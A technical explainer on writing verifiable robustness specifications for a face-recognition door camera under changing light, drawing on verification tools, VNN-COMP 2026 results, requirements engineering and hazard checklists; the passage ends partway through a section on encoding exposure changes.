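# Turning an informal requirement into verifiable robustness specifications: face recognition under changing light

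## What a verifier can prove about a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. The program that does this, called a verifier, needs the network and a specification, which is a mathematical statement about the network's inputs and outputs. People who buy or run a system usually have a requirement, a sentence in ordinary language about what the system should do, but rarely a specification, so someone has to translate the requirement into one.

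Suppose a company has a door camera at its staff entrance. Software crops each face from the video into a 112 × 112 pixel colour image, a neural network compares the face with those of the staff, and the door opens if there is a match. The company asks that the camera "should recognise faces under lighting variations". A verifier cannot check this requirement because it specifies neither a set of images nor a condition on the network's output.

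A complete translation is not available. As Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, which is why people train networks for such tasks. But people can write down narrower properties that a good network ought to have. Researchers have most often studied robustness, the property that a small change to the input should not change the decision.

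### Images, networks and embeddings

The network receives an image as a vector x, which is a list of numbers. A door-camera image has 112 × 112 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so x has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. The network is a function f that turns this vector into a shorter one. It alternates weighted sums with simple non-linear steps, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so the trained network f is an ordinary mathematical function.

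The simplest network for the door would be a closed-list classifier. It has one output score per employee, and the system picks the employee with the highest score. This is awkward in practice because every new hire means retraining, and the system always identifies a stranger as one of the employees.

Face networks usually output an embedding instead, a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents the face. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart. When an employee enrols, the system stores the embedding e of a reference photograph. At the door, it computes f(x) for the new image, measures the distance ‖f(x) − e‖, and declares a match if the distance is below a threshold τ. It refuses entry to a stranger whose embedding is at least τ from every stored one.

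### Local robustness and the pixel ball

Let x be an image of an employee whom the network identifies correctly, and let S(x) be a perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of x that the specification covers. A closed-list classifier is locally robust at x if the score of the correct employee c exceeds every other score on the whole set:

for every x′ in S(x) and every j ≠ c: f_c(x′) > f_j(x′)

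For the embedding network the condition becomes a distance:

for every x′ in S(x): ‖f(x′) − e‖ < τ

Both formulas are local, so a proof of either covers only images close to one photograph. It does not carry over to another photograph of the same employee taken a minute later.

The perturbation set that verification research uses most is the pixel ball (mathematicians call it the L-infinity ball). It contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a number epsilon:

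|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to 37,632

With ε = 0.01, a pixel value of 0.50 may lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, regardless of its neighbours' values. Albarghouthi uses this set, with ε = 0.1, to express that a handwritten digit should keep its label when the picture gets slightly brighter or darker. The set contains those brighter and darker pictures, but also a vast number of speckled ones, with some pixels up and others down, that no lamp would produce. Other sets follow lighting more closely, but this one is easy for a verifier to handle because it is one interval per pixel value.

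### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can finish in three ways. It may prove the specification, which means no image in the set violates it. It may find a counterexample, an image in the set on which the network decides wrongly, and anyone can check this by running the network on that image. Or it may give no answer because it ran out of time or its calculations were too imprecise, in which case the company still doesn't know whether the door camera meets the specification.

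Testing can find counterexamples, but it cannot prove that a property holds for every input. Even if the camera stores only 256 levels per colour, a pixel ball with ε = 2/255 allows up to five levels for each of the 37,632 values. This gives roughly 10 to the power of 26,000 possible images, so testing a billion of them would cover a negligible fraction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also distinguishes a certificate for every input in a declared set from a score on a test set.

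Testers can do better than random sampling by using projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's own gradients to steer an image towards a wrong decision and often succeeds within seconds. When PGD fails, that is weak evidence that the network is robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which contain counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. A baseline tool that relies on PGD for its search found none of these counterexamples, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

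### How a proof works

The basic technique passes the whole set through the network at once, as intervals. Albarghouthi gives the example of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The smallest sum is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5, so the result lies in [2, 5]. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier only needs to apply it to the two ends, which gives [2, 5] again. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has an interval for each output score. If the correct employee's score lies in [0.3, 0.4] and the only rival's in [0.1, 0.2], the verifier has proved that the correct employee scores higher for every image in the set. If the correct employee's score lies in [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two ranges overlap and the verifier can't conclude either way, because the intervals may include values that no image produces.

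These impossible values arise because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. For x in [0, 1], it gives the range [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0.

A small made-up example shows the problem and the cure. Suppose one pixel value x lies in [0.4, 0.6], a neuron computes h = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the margin between the correct score and its rival is

m = 2h − x + 0.55

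The specification holds if m is always positive. Interval arithmetic gives x − 0.5 in [−0.1, 0.1], so h lies in [0, 0.1] and m in [−0.05, 0.35]. The lower end is negative, so there is no proof yet. The verifier now splits on the ReLU:

- If x is at least 0.5, the neuron is active and h is exactly x − 0.5. Then m = x − 0.45, which lies in [0.05, 0.15].
- If x is at most 0.5, the neuron is inactive and h is 0. Then m = 0.55 − x, which also lies in [0.05, 0.15].

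The margin is positive in both cases, and the cases together cover every allowed x, so the specification holds. Most modern verifiers combine bounds and case splits in this way, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). This method is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a version in which the verifier keeps a queue of open cases and splits those it cannot settle. The proof is complete when the queue is empty.

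Only unstable neurons, whose input interval runs from below zero to above it, need a split. But k of them can produce 2^k cases, and the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers therefore try to split as little as possible by replacing the ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this step in detail. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), and the verifier can choose the most useful α. With α = ½ in the example, h is at least ½(x − 0.5), so m is at least (x − 0.5) − x + 0.55 = 0.05, and the proof needs no split. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, and splitting becomes necessary.

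### Writing the specification down

Verifiers read specifications in a common format, VNN-LIB. Here is a query for a closed-list door camera with three employees, where the first is the correct match and ε = 0.01. A complete file also has an opening line with the version number.

```
(declare-network doorcam
  (declare-input  X real [1,3,112,112])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0,0,0] 0.49))
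(assert (<= X[0,0,0,0] 0.51))
; ... two such lines for each of the other 37,631 values

(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The last assertion states that a wrong employee scores at least as high as the right one. It negates the specification because the query describes a counterexample for the verifier to search for. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that the specification is proved, and "satisfiable" means that the verifier has found an image that violates it.

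For an embedding network, the last assertion would have to state that the distance to e is at least τ. An engineer can write the squared distance into the query or add the distance calculation to the network as a final layer. A competition benchmark on power grids takes the second approach for formulas that the format could not express.

Version 2.0 of the format appeared in May 2026. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the previous version had no formal grammar, so tools read incompatible dialects, and that it allowed only one network with one input and one output. The new version gives every query a precise mathematical meaning, which the team formalised in the proof assistant Agda. It also lets a query declare several networks, or two copies of the same one. A query about the door camera could use two copies if the enrolment photograph is also allowed to vary,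 since both images then pass through the same network.

The word "real" in the query is another addition. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which involve rounding, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact. Writing "real" permits this and means accepting that the proof may not hold for the deployed network in borderline cases.

### What tools could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was close behind with 3,108. These totals combine image networks with aircraft controllers that have only five inputs, so the results on the image benchmarks are more relevant to a door camera.

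| Benchmark | Networks | Changes covered | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18, all proved |
| MetaRoom | up to 7.4 million parameters | tiny camera movements, as one interval per pixel value | 99 of 100, 93 proved |
| Certified training | seven-layer convolutional networks | pixel ball, ε = 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60, 27 proved |
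| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | pixel ball, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200, all proved |
| Traffic signs | up to 1.7 million parameters, mostly binary | pixel ball, ε from 1 to 15 (presumably out of 255) | 36 of 45, none proved |

Whether a verifier succeeds does not depend on network size alone. Verifiers solved every problem for the largest network, though Ladner and colleagues state no epsilon for it and some of its problems change only a single pixel. Verifiers had more trouble with the much smaller vision transformers. A door-camera image has a quarter as many values as a VGGNet16 input, so existing tools can accept an input of that size.

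The share of images a verifier can prove robust depends heavily on ε and on how the network was trained. The certified-training networks were trained with a method designed to make later proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network trained for ε = 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For ε = 8/255, about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, the corresponding network classifies 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%. A company would probably not accept a door camera with a similar error rate, about four faces in ten. The 60 competition problems deliberately over-represent hard cases, so 38 of 60 is not a typical success rate.

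Verifiers have bugs too. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, yet NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, far more than the overall winner. The proposers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier, so ACT's result could reflect either a better tool or a bug. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

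None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns faces. They mention lighting once, as one reason traffic signs are hard to recognise, but that benchmark's specifications are plain pixel balls. Another benchmark reuses problems from an older set called Cifar Biasfield. A bias field is a smooth change of intensity across an image, and is probably the closest the 2026 competition came to representing uneven light, such as that from a lamp over a door.

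## Splitting the requirement into components

No ready-made benchmark covers faces in changing light, so the company has to write its own specifications for the door camera. Engineers usually split the requirement into components, each a specification that a verifier can check separately. Proving the components is only worth the effort if together they ensure that the company's requirement is met. Software engineers have had a precise condition for when this holds since the 1990s.

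### When specifications imply a requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the condition in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguish the machine, which developers build, from the environment, the part of the real world relevant to the project. In their definitions, listed in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment. Zave writes on her page about the paper that requirements are only about the environment. A domain assumption describes what is true of the environment with or without the machine. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that developers can implement directly.

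Employees, lamps, sunlight and the door lock all belong to the environment. The network has no access to them, so its specification can only mention pixel values and embeddings. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), call a goal unrealizable by a component if it refers to something the component cannot monitor or control. "Recognise faces under lighting variations" is therefore unrealizable by the network. The remedy is to restate the goal in terms of what the network can monitor or control, and to add an assumption that connects the restated goal to the original.

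Their example is an aircraft whose reverse thrust should be available whenever it is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot sense movement over the ground, so engineers can instead specify that reverse thrust is available when the wheels are turning, and assume that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft moves on the runway. The assumption fails on a wet runway, where an aircraft can slide on a film of water. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that this assumption may have caused a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. If so, the engineers derived the specification correctly but from a false premise.

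Van Lamsweerde writes the general condition as

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

The condition is that if the machine meets its specifications, the assumptions about the environment are true, and the domain properties (facts such as natural laws) hold, then the environment satisfies the requirement. The premises must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises imply anything. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls the condition the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

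For splitting a goal G into subgoals, van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, gives three tests:

- The split is complete if the subgoals and the domain properties together imply G.
- It is consistent if they do not contradict each other.
- It is minimal if dropping any subgoal would break the implication.

An incomplete split leaves requirements out, while a split that is not minimal creates unnecessary work.

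### The premises behind the door camera

For the door camera, the argument from proofs to requirement needs four premises:

1. Specification: for every photograph x in a chosen collection, and for every component i, the network matches all images in the perturbation set S_i(x) to the right employee.
2. Photographs: whenever an employee comes to the door, the collection contains the picture that the camera would have taken of them at that moment in normal light.
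3. Light: any lighting in the operating domain turns that picture into an image that lies in at least one of the sets S_i(x).
4. Rest of the system: the software crops the face in the same way, runs the same network that the verifier analysed, and opens the door on a match.

The requirement follows from the premises. Suppose an employee, Anna, arrives at dusk. The collection holds a picture x of her in the same pose in normal light, and the dusk image lies in some S_i(x). The network matches the dusk image to Anna, and the door opens.

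The premise about photographs is false because Anna never holds her head exactly the same way twice. Local robustness proofs therefore never strictly imply the requirement. Instead, the company can attempt a proof for each photograph in a random sample and use the share that succeed, say 940 of 1,000, to estimate how often the premises hold at the door. This replaces "always" with "in at least X% of cases". Van Lamsweerde warns that such probabilistic requirements make these arguments much more complicated and that engineers have little support for handling them.

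Whether the premise about light holds depends on how the company splits the requirement. If the sets S_i(x) leave out some lighting that occurs at the door, every component can be true and Anna may still be locked out.

### What the sentence leaves open

Before anyone can write down a set S_i(x), someone has to settle several questions that the company's sentence does not answer.

| Words | Open question | What depends on it |
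|---|---|---|
| recognise | Does the employee first present a badge, or must the system find them among all staff? | One distance to check, or a comparison with every stored embedding |
| recognise | Must the system also refuse strangers? | A second condition, with a distance of at least τ |
| recognise | Must every video frame match, or one frame within two seconds? | A property of single images, or of sequences |
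| recognise | Must the decision be correct, or only the same as in normal light? | Whether the specification needs the employee's true identity |
| faces | Do glasses, beards, masks and turned heads count? | Which photographs go into the collection |
| lighting variations | Is the comparison with the enrolment photograph or with a picture taken at the door? | Which image lies at the centre of the set |
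| lighting variations | Does the camera adjust its exposure? | How a change in light alters the pixel values |
| lighting variations | Do dusk, a failed lamp and sun in the lens all count? | How large the sets have to be |

A robustness requirement can cover either whether decisions stay correct or whether they stay the same. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, define a requirement of each kind for image-recognition software. Correctness-preservation means that the software is at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation compares the software's answers before and after the change, so the images don't need labels. In a small illustration, they gave the image classifier ResNet50 three photographs and six versions with altered brightness. It was right on one third of the originals and one third of the altered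 images, which satisfies correctness-preservation. It kept its original answer on all three of the least altered images but only five of the six overall, which violates prediction-preservation. A network that is wrong two times out of three can therefore satisfy a requirement that only compares its accuracy on original and altered images, so the company also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

Hu and colleagues state both requirements as averages over a population of images and check them by sampling. A verifier instead needs a statement about every image in a set. Seshia, Desai and colleagues survey the different kinds of such statements in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. Like Albarghouthi, they doubt that anyone can formally specify a task that mimics human perception, but they point out that the larger system can have a specification. Their example is an emergency brake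 that must keep a moving car a minimum distance from obstacles. For the door, the specification might be that it unlocks within two seconds when an enrolled employee faces the camera and stays locked for everyone else.

For the network itself, their survey covers local robustness and several alternatives. With semantic invariance, engineers group inputs into classes and require the same output throughout each class, for example for all pictures of Anna regardless of the lamp. Fairness properties could limit differences in treatment between employees with different skin tones. Temporal properties apply to networks that process sequences, such as video. Monotonicity, where a larger input must give a larger output, suits loan decisions better than face recognition, because more light doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues note that brightening an image makes objects easier to see if the image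 is dark but harder to see if it is already bright.

The kind closest to the company's sentence is what Seshia and colleagues call semantic robustness. It starts from a description s of the scene, such as the positions of the lamp and the face, and a rendering procedure R that turns the description into an image:

for all s and s′ with s ≈ s′: f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The first ≈ means that the scenes are similar, and the second means that the outputs are similar. The engineer bounds how far the lamp moves rather than how much each pixel changes. The difficult part is supplying R, a procedure that must render faces accurately enough, and Seshia and colleagues say that much work remains on this.

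### Normal, darkened and brightened images

Zhongkui Ma's guide for practitioners, *Formal Specifications*, handles the same requirement more simply by splitting it into three components: the network should correctly classify faces in normal lighting, in darkened images and in brightened images. The engineer simulates darkening and brightening by lowering or raising pixel values by a bounded amount, then writes a robustness property with a suitable epsilon for each component and verifies each property separately.

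The component for normal lighting contains no change, so its perturbation set is just {x}, and checking it for one photograph means running the network once. Applied to all pictures taken in normal light, the component is a claim about accuracy, which the company should support by testing. If the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 independently chosen photographs, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, because a network with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. Verification adds nothing to either check. The unchanged photograph also belongs to both the darkened and the brightened set, so a proof for either set already covers the correct decision on x. The split is therefore not minimal in van Lamsweerde's sense for the verified photographs.

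The other two components are open to more than one reading. If the engineer uses the ordinary pixel ball around x for both, they are the same specification, and one of them is redundant. Ma's descriptions fit one-sided boxes better:

darkened: x_i − ε ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i for every i

brightened: x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + ε for every i

These boxes cover more than a uniform change. The darkened box also includes a soft shadow on one cheek and a filter that removes only blue, as long as no value falls by more than ε. The boxes are also convenient for a verifier because proofs get much harder as the radius grows, and the darkened box is the same set as a pixel ball of radius only ε/2 around a photograph that is ε/2 darker throughout.

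But in the darkened box no pixel value can rise, and in the brightened box none can fall. To see how much of the pixel ball this leaves out, assume that no value of x is within ε of 0 or 1. Each of the n values can go either up or down, so the pixel ball consists of 2^n smaller boxes of equal volume, one for every combination of ups and downs. The darkened box is the combination with only downs, and the brightened box the one with only ups. Together they fill

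2 / 2^n = 2^(1−n)

of the volume. With one pixel value this is everything, with two it is half, and with three a quarter. With n = 37,632 it is about 10 to the power of −11,328.

A network can satisfy both components and still fail between them. Suppose that the value on the left cheek changes by a and the value on the right cheek by b, each by at most 0.1 in either direction, and that the margin by which the right employee wins is

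m = 0.15 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

which equals 0.15 − |a − b|. If both values fall, or both rise, a and b differ by at most 0.1 and the margin is at least 0.05, so a verifier proves both components. If the left cheek gets brighter by 0.1 and the right cheek darker by 0.1, the margin is −0.05 and the network picks the wrong employee.

A lamp at one side of the door can produce this kind of image if the camera adjusts its exposure, as many do. With a fixed exposure, switching on an extra lamp raises every pixel value or leaves it the same, so the picture belongs in the brightened box if ε is large enough. Now suppose the camera adjusts its exposure, both halves of the face have the value 0.50, and the lamp would raise the left half to 0.80. The average would be 0.65, and if the camera scales the picture back to an average of 0.50, the left half ends up at about 0.62 and the right half at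 about 0.38. The picture is then in neither box, however large ε is. The same happens with a fixed exposure if the light moves from the front to the side, so that one cheek gains light and the other loses it.

The volume figure of 10 to the power of −11,328 does not measure the share of lighting changes that the two components miss. Nearly all of the pixel ball consists of speckled images that no lamp produces, and a company has little reason to care that the two boxes leave them out. The images that real lamps produce depend on only a few quantities, such as the strength and direction of the light, so they fill none of the ball's volume.

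The gap remains, though, because a single plausible image outside both boxes makes the split incomplete. Its size is different when calculated only over lighting changes. In a simple model, the change varies linearly from p at the left edge of the picture to q at the right edge, with p and q each between −ε and ε. The picture is in one of the boxes only if p and q have the same sign, which is true for half of all combinations. If the change can differ at all four corners and blends smoothly between them, only 2 of the 16 sign combinations qualify, or one eighth. Some kinds of light are far more common than others at a real door, so these fractions are not probabilities there, but they do suggest that the split misses a substantial share of lighting changes even without noise.

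### Splitting by cause or by operating condition

The company could list the physical causes of a change in pixel values, or the conditions in which the door has to work, instead of asking whether the values go up or down.

| Split | Components for the door | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | darkened, brightened | One interval per pixel value, which any verifier accepts | Images in which some values rise and others fall |
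| Physical cause | light level, contrast, direction, colour, shadow, sensor noise | A few measurable numbers describe each cause | Images with several causes at work |
| Operating condition | overcast day, low sun, lamp at night, failed lamp | The site manager can judge whether the list covers the year | Changes within a condition, until someone defines its set of images |

Van Lamsweerde describes how to split a goal by cases. In his running example, an ambulance service has to mobilise an ambulance that is either on the road or at its station, and each case gets its own subgoal. The pattern also includes a domain property stating that one of the two cases always applies, because without it the subgoals do not imply the goal. For darkened and brightened images, the corresponding property would be that either every pixel value falls or every pixel value rises, which is false.

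A list of operating conditions can meet this test. At any moment it is either light or dark outside, the lamp either works or does not, and the sun is either low enough to shine on the entrance or not. The site manager knows these facts and can notice a missing condition. But "lamp at night" does not define a set of images. To do that, an engineer has to describe how the lamp changes the picture, and the physical causes are more useful for this: the light level drops, the light comes from above, the colours become warmer, and the noise grows because the camera amplifies a weaker signal. A single night-time picture combines all four, so components that each allow only one cause do not cover it.

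The list of operating conditions is therefore better for checking that nothing is missing, and the list of causes is better for writing down the sets. If the company only has time for one list, the conditions are probably the better choice, because an engineer can work out later which causes are present at night but couldn't tell from a list of causes that the lamp sometimes fails.

Van Lamsweerde also describes obstacle analysis, a way to search for missing cases. An obstacle is a condition that makes the goal fail, given what is known about the environment. The analyst negates the goal, asks what could make the negation true, and repeats the question for each answer. In the ambulance example, a mobilised ambulance can arrive late because it is lost, stuck in traffic or broken down, and it gets lost if the area is unfamiliar and the satellite navigation is not working. The list of obstacles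 is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. This test depends on what the analyst knows about the environment, so a list can pass it and still omit an obstacle nobody thought of.

*From Worlds to Machines* describes a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this only happens when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine. This case is easy to overlook because air conditioning appears to have nothing to do with brakes. The door camera's automatic exposure can be overlooked in the same way, because it is part of the camera and not the lighting.

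### A checklist of visual hazards

A company can start this search with *CV-HAZOP* (2015), in which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted a standard method of risk analysis, the Hazard and Operability Analysis, to computer vision. Analysts model the system, divide it into locations, choose parameters that describe each location, pick a set of guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse", and ask what every combination of parameter and guide word could mean.

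Their model follows light through the scene and has seven locations: the light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), the single object, the relations between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. For the light sources, "less" combined with "position" means a lamp is closer than expected, and "reverse" combined with "beam" means it points the wrong way. The team had 52 parameters and 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense, and others had several meanings. After a year of work, in which at least three authors covered each location, the list had 947 entries.

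The list is generic, so users have to select the entries that matter for their task. They first describe what the system is for and where it must work, then check whether each entry's meaning, consequence and hazard apply. In a trial on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, six experts found 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106. To check whether the hazards affect performance, the team marked the affected areas in test images and ran six stereo algorithms on the images. On two sets of indoor images, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.15 to 1.97 times as high as in the whole image. This supports using the list to identify difficult images, though the evidence comes from stereo vision and not from face recognition.

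Hu and colleagues have published the copy they worked with, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, which is longer than the original because it often spreads one combination over several numbered rows. Its first 178 rows deal with light sources. Some of them translate readily to a staff entrance:

| Hazard in the checklist | Example at the door | Usual effect on pixel values | Covered by a one-sided box? |
|---|---|---|---|
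| Light source too strong | Afternoon sun on the face | Rise | Yes, if ε is large enough |
| Fewer light sources than expected | One of two lamps fails | Fall | Yes, if ε is large enough |
| Exposure out of step with the light source | Flickering lamp | Rise or fall together | Yes, if ε is large enough |
| Wrong side of objects lit | Low sun behind the employee | Background rises, face falls | No |
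| Light source very close | Lamp beside the camera | Near parts rise, far parts fall | No |
| Light with only a few colours | Yellow street lamp instead of daylight | Red rises, blue falls | No |

The checklist is useful for finding cases like the last three, which someone thinking only of "darker" and "brighter" would probably miss. It does not define the components mathematically, so an engineer still has to turn an entry such as "wrong side of objects are lit" into a set of images.

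Hu and colleagues used the checklist to decide which image changes deserve a requirement. They began with 1,470 entries and removed those about the algorithm, the number of cameras and events over time, because no change to a single image can represent them. That left 954. Separately, they collected 50 image transformations from a software library, Albumentations, and a robustness benchmark, ImageNet-C. They kept the 45 that corresponded to an entry in the checklist, as defocus blur does to an entry about the camera's focus. They then dropped transformations that cannot vary continuously in strength, which left 31. Several of these corresponded to the same entry, so they kept one per entry and ended up with eight: RGB (a shift of the colour channels), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. They then set the range for each through experiments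 with about 2,000 people.

So the final choice depended on the software as much as on the hazards. Checking existing transformations against a list of hazards shows which transformations are relevant, but not which hazards lack one. If each transformation covers one entry, eight transformations leave more than 940 of the 954 entries without a requirement. That was reasonable for a demonstration, and the eight include several that matter at the door, such as brightness, contrast and colour. None of them represents light from one side or a cast shadow. A company that copied the eight would have the same gap as with darkened and brightened boxes, so it should go through the rows on light sources before looking for software.

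Zendel and colleagues planned to extend their list with experience from systems in use. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), they later did a similar analysis for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and found that many hazards for cameras, such as reflections, also degrade LiDAR data.

### Four faults of a specification

Once the company has a list of components, each one can still be a bad specification. Ma names four faults.

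A specification is vacuous if it is trivially true. Ma's example is "the network's output is a vector of numbers". The specification for the door can be vacuous in less obvious ways. If the network scales all embeddings to length 1, two of them are never more than 2 apart, so with a match threshold of 2.1 every such network satisfies the specification, and the door opens for anyone. A typing error can also make the specification vacuous. If someone swaps the bounds of one pixel value, so that it must be at least 0.51 and at most 0.49, the set contains no images, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports a proof. Two simple precautions are to confirm that the set contains the original photograph and to run the verifier on a network that ought to fail.

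A specification is unsatisfiable if no network could meet it. (A verifier's answer "unsatisfiable" has a different meaning, that the specification is proved.) Ma's example is a network that must classify all handwritten digits correctly even when every pixel can take any value. For a closed-list door camera, specifications for different people already contradict each other when each pixel can change by half the full range (ε = 0.5), because a uniform grey picture with all values at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. The grey picture is therefore in the pixel balls around both Anna's photograph and her colleague Ben's, and the network would have to identify it as both people. Each specification is satisfiable alone, Anna's for instance by a network that always answers "Anna", so an engineer who checks them separately will not find the contradiction. This is why van Lamsweerde tests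 a set of subgoals for consistency as a whole.

A specification is too narrow if it covers only special cases of the requirement. The darkened and brightened boxes are too narrow even together, and so would be a component that allows only uniform changes in brightness. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the split is incomplete. Ma also warns of the opposite mistake, over-specification, such as prescribing exact output values when only the decision matters. If the company required Anna's embedding to hardly move, a verifier might reject a network that always matches her correctly.

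Ma recommends starting with a simple specification and refining it. If the proof succeeds but the engineer doesn't trust the result, the specification was too weak, and if the verifier runs out of time, it was too broad. The first diagnosis is sound, but the second needs caution because a verifier can also run out of time on a reasonable specification if the network is large or the bounds are loose. An engineer who keeps shrinking the sets until the proof succeeds may end up with a specification that the tool can handle but that no longer matches the company's requirement.

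The last fault is a specification that is formally correct but does not express what its author meant. Ma's example is verifying one image when the aim was to verify a representative sample. The definition of local robustness in the same guide also has two meanings. The formula requires the true label on the whole perturbation set, while the explanation below it requires the same class as for the original image. These requirements are equivalent only if the network classifies the original image correctly. If the network mistakes Anna for Ben both in normal light and in the dark, it satisfies the explanation but violates the formula.

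A verifier cannot detect this fault, because both versions are valid mathematics. In Zave and Jackson's framework, every basic term needs a designation, an informal description of what the term refers to in the environment. For the door camera, one designation would state that c is the person who was standing in front of the camera, not the person the network named. Ma also suggests running the network on a few test images before starting the verifier, to see whether the specification accepts the results it should.

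## Encoding a lighting change as a set of images

An entry in a list of hazards, such as low sun behind the employee, becomes a component once an engineer has stated exactly which images it covers. The usual method is to choose a function g that changes a photograph x according to one or more numbers p, and to give each number a range. The perturbation set then consists of every image that g can produce:

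S(x) = { g(x, p) : each number in p lies within its range }

The function determines what kind of change the set contains, and the ranges determine how strong the change can be. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that the pixel ball is the special case in which p holds a separate number for every pixel value and g adds these numbers to the photograph. For the door camera, the pixel ball has 37,632 parameters, while most encodings of a lighting change have one or two.

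### Formulas for common changes

| Encoding | New pixel value x′_i | Parameter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | x_i + p_i | 37,632 numbers p_i, each from −ε to ε | Any change that moves a single value by more than ε |
| Uniform shift | x_i + b | b from −β to β | Changes that affect bright and dark areas differently |
| Contrast about a mean | μ + c(x_i − μ) | c from 1 − γ to 1 + γ | Changes in average brightness |
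| Haze | (1 − h)x_i + hC_i | h from 0 (clear) up to at most 1 (solid colour) | Haze that varies across the picture |
| Exposure | min(1, k^(1/2.2) · x_i) | k, the factor by which the light changes | Sensor noise and light from a new direction |

The formulas for the uniform shift and for contrast come from *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a study of a network under development at Airbus. The shift is the simplest way to express "brighter or darker", but it adds the same amount to every pixel, whereas doubling the light raises the pixel values of a grey jacket far more than those of black hair.

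A contrast factor c above 1 makes light areas lighter and dark areas darker, and a factor below 1 moves every value towards μ. Elboher and colleagues fix μ at 0.2585, the mean pixel value. Other researchers define "contrast" differently. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) stretches values away from 0.5 and only increases contrast. *VerifIoU* (2024), which deals with object detection, multiplies every value by a factor, so μ is in effect 0. With a factor of 1.25, a dark pixel value of 0.20 becomes 0.185 in Elboher and colleagues' version, 0.125 in *DeepCert* and 0.25 in *VerifIoU*. Because a component called "contrast" can make the same pixel darker or brighter, a company should ask its supplier for the formula.

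Haze mixes the photograph with a fixed colour C. Paterson and colleagues assume that the haze is equally dense everywhere, and acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model. If C is grey, adding haze is the same as reducing the contrast about C, with c = 1 − h. There is rarely much fog between a door camera and a face one metre away, but a dirty lens or sunlight scattered inside the lens probably has a similar effect.

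The exposure formula follows from how cameras store light. A sensor measures light in proportion to its strength, but most cameras then raise the measurement to a power of about 1/2.2, which leaves more of the 256 levels for dark shades. The 2.2 is known as gamma. A stored value x corresponds to an amount of light x^2.2, so if the light changes by a factor k, the new stored value is

(k · x^2.2)^(1/2.2) = k^(1/2.2) · x

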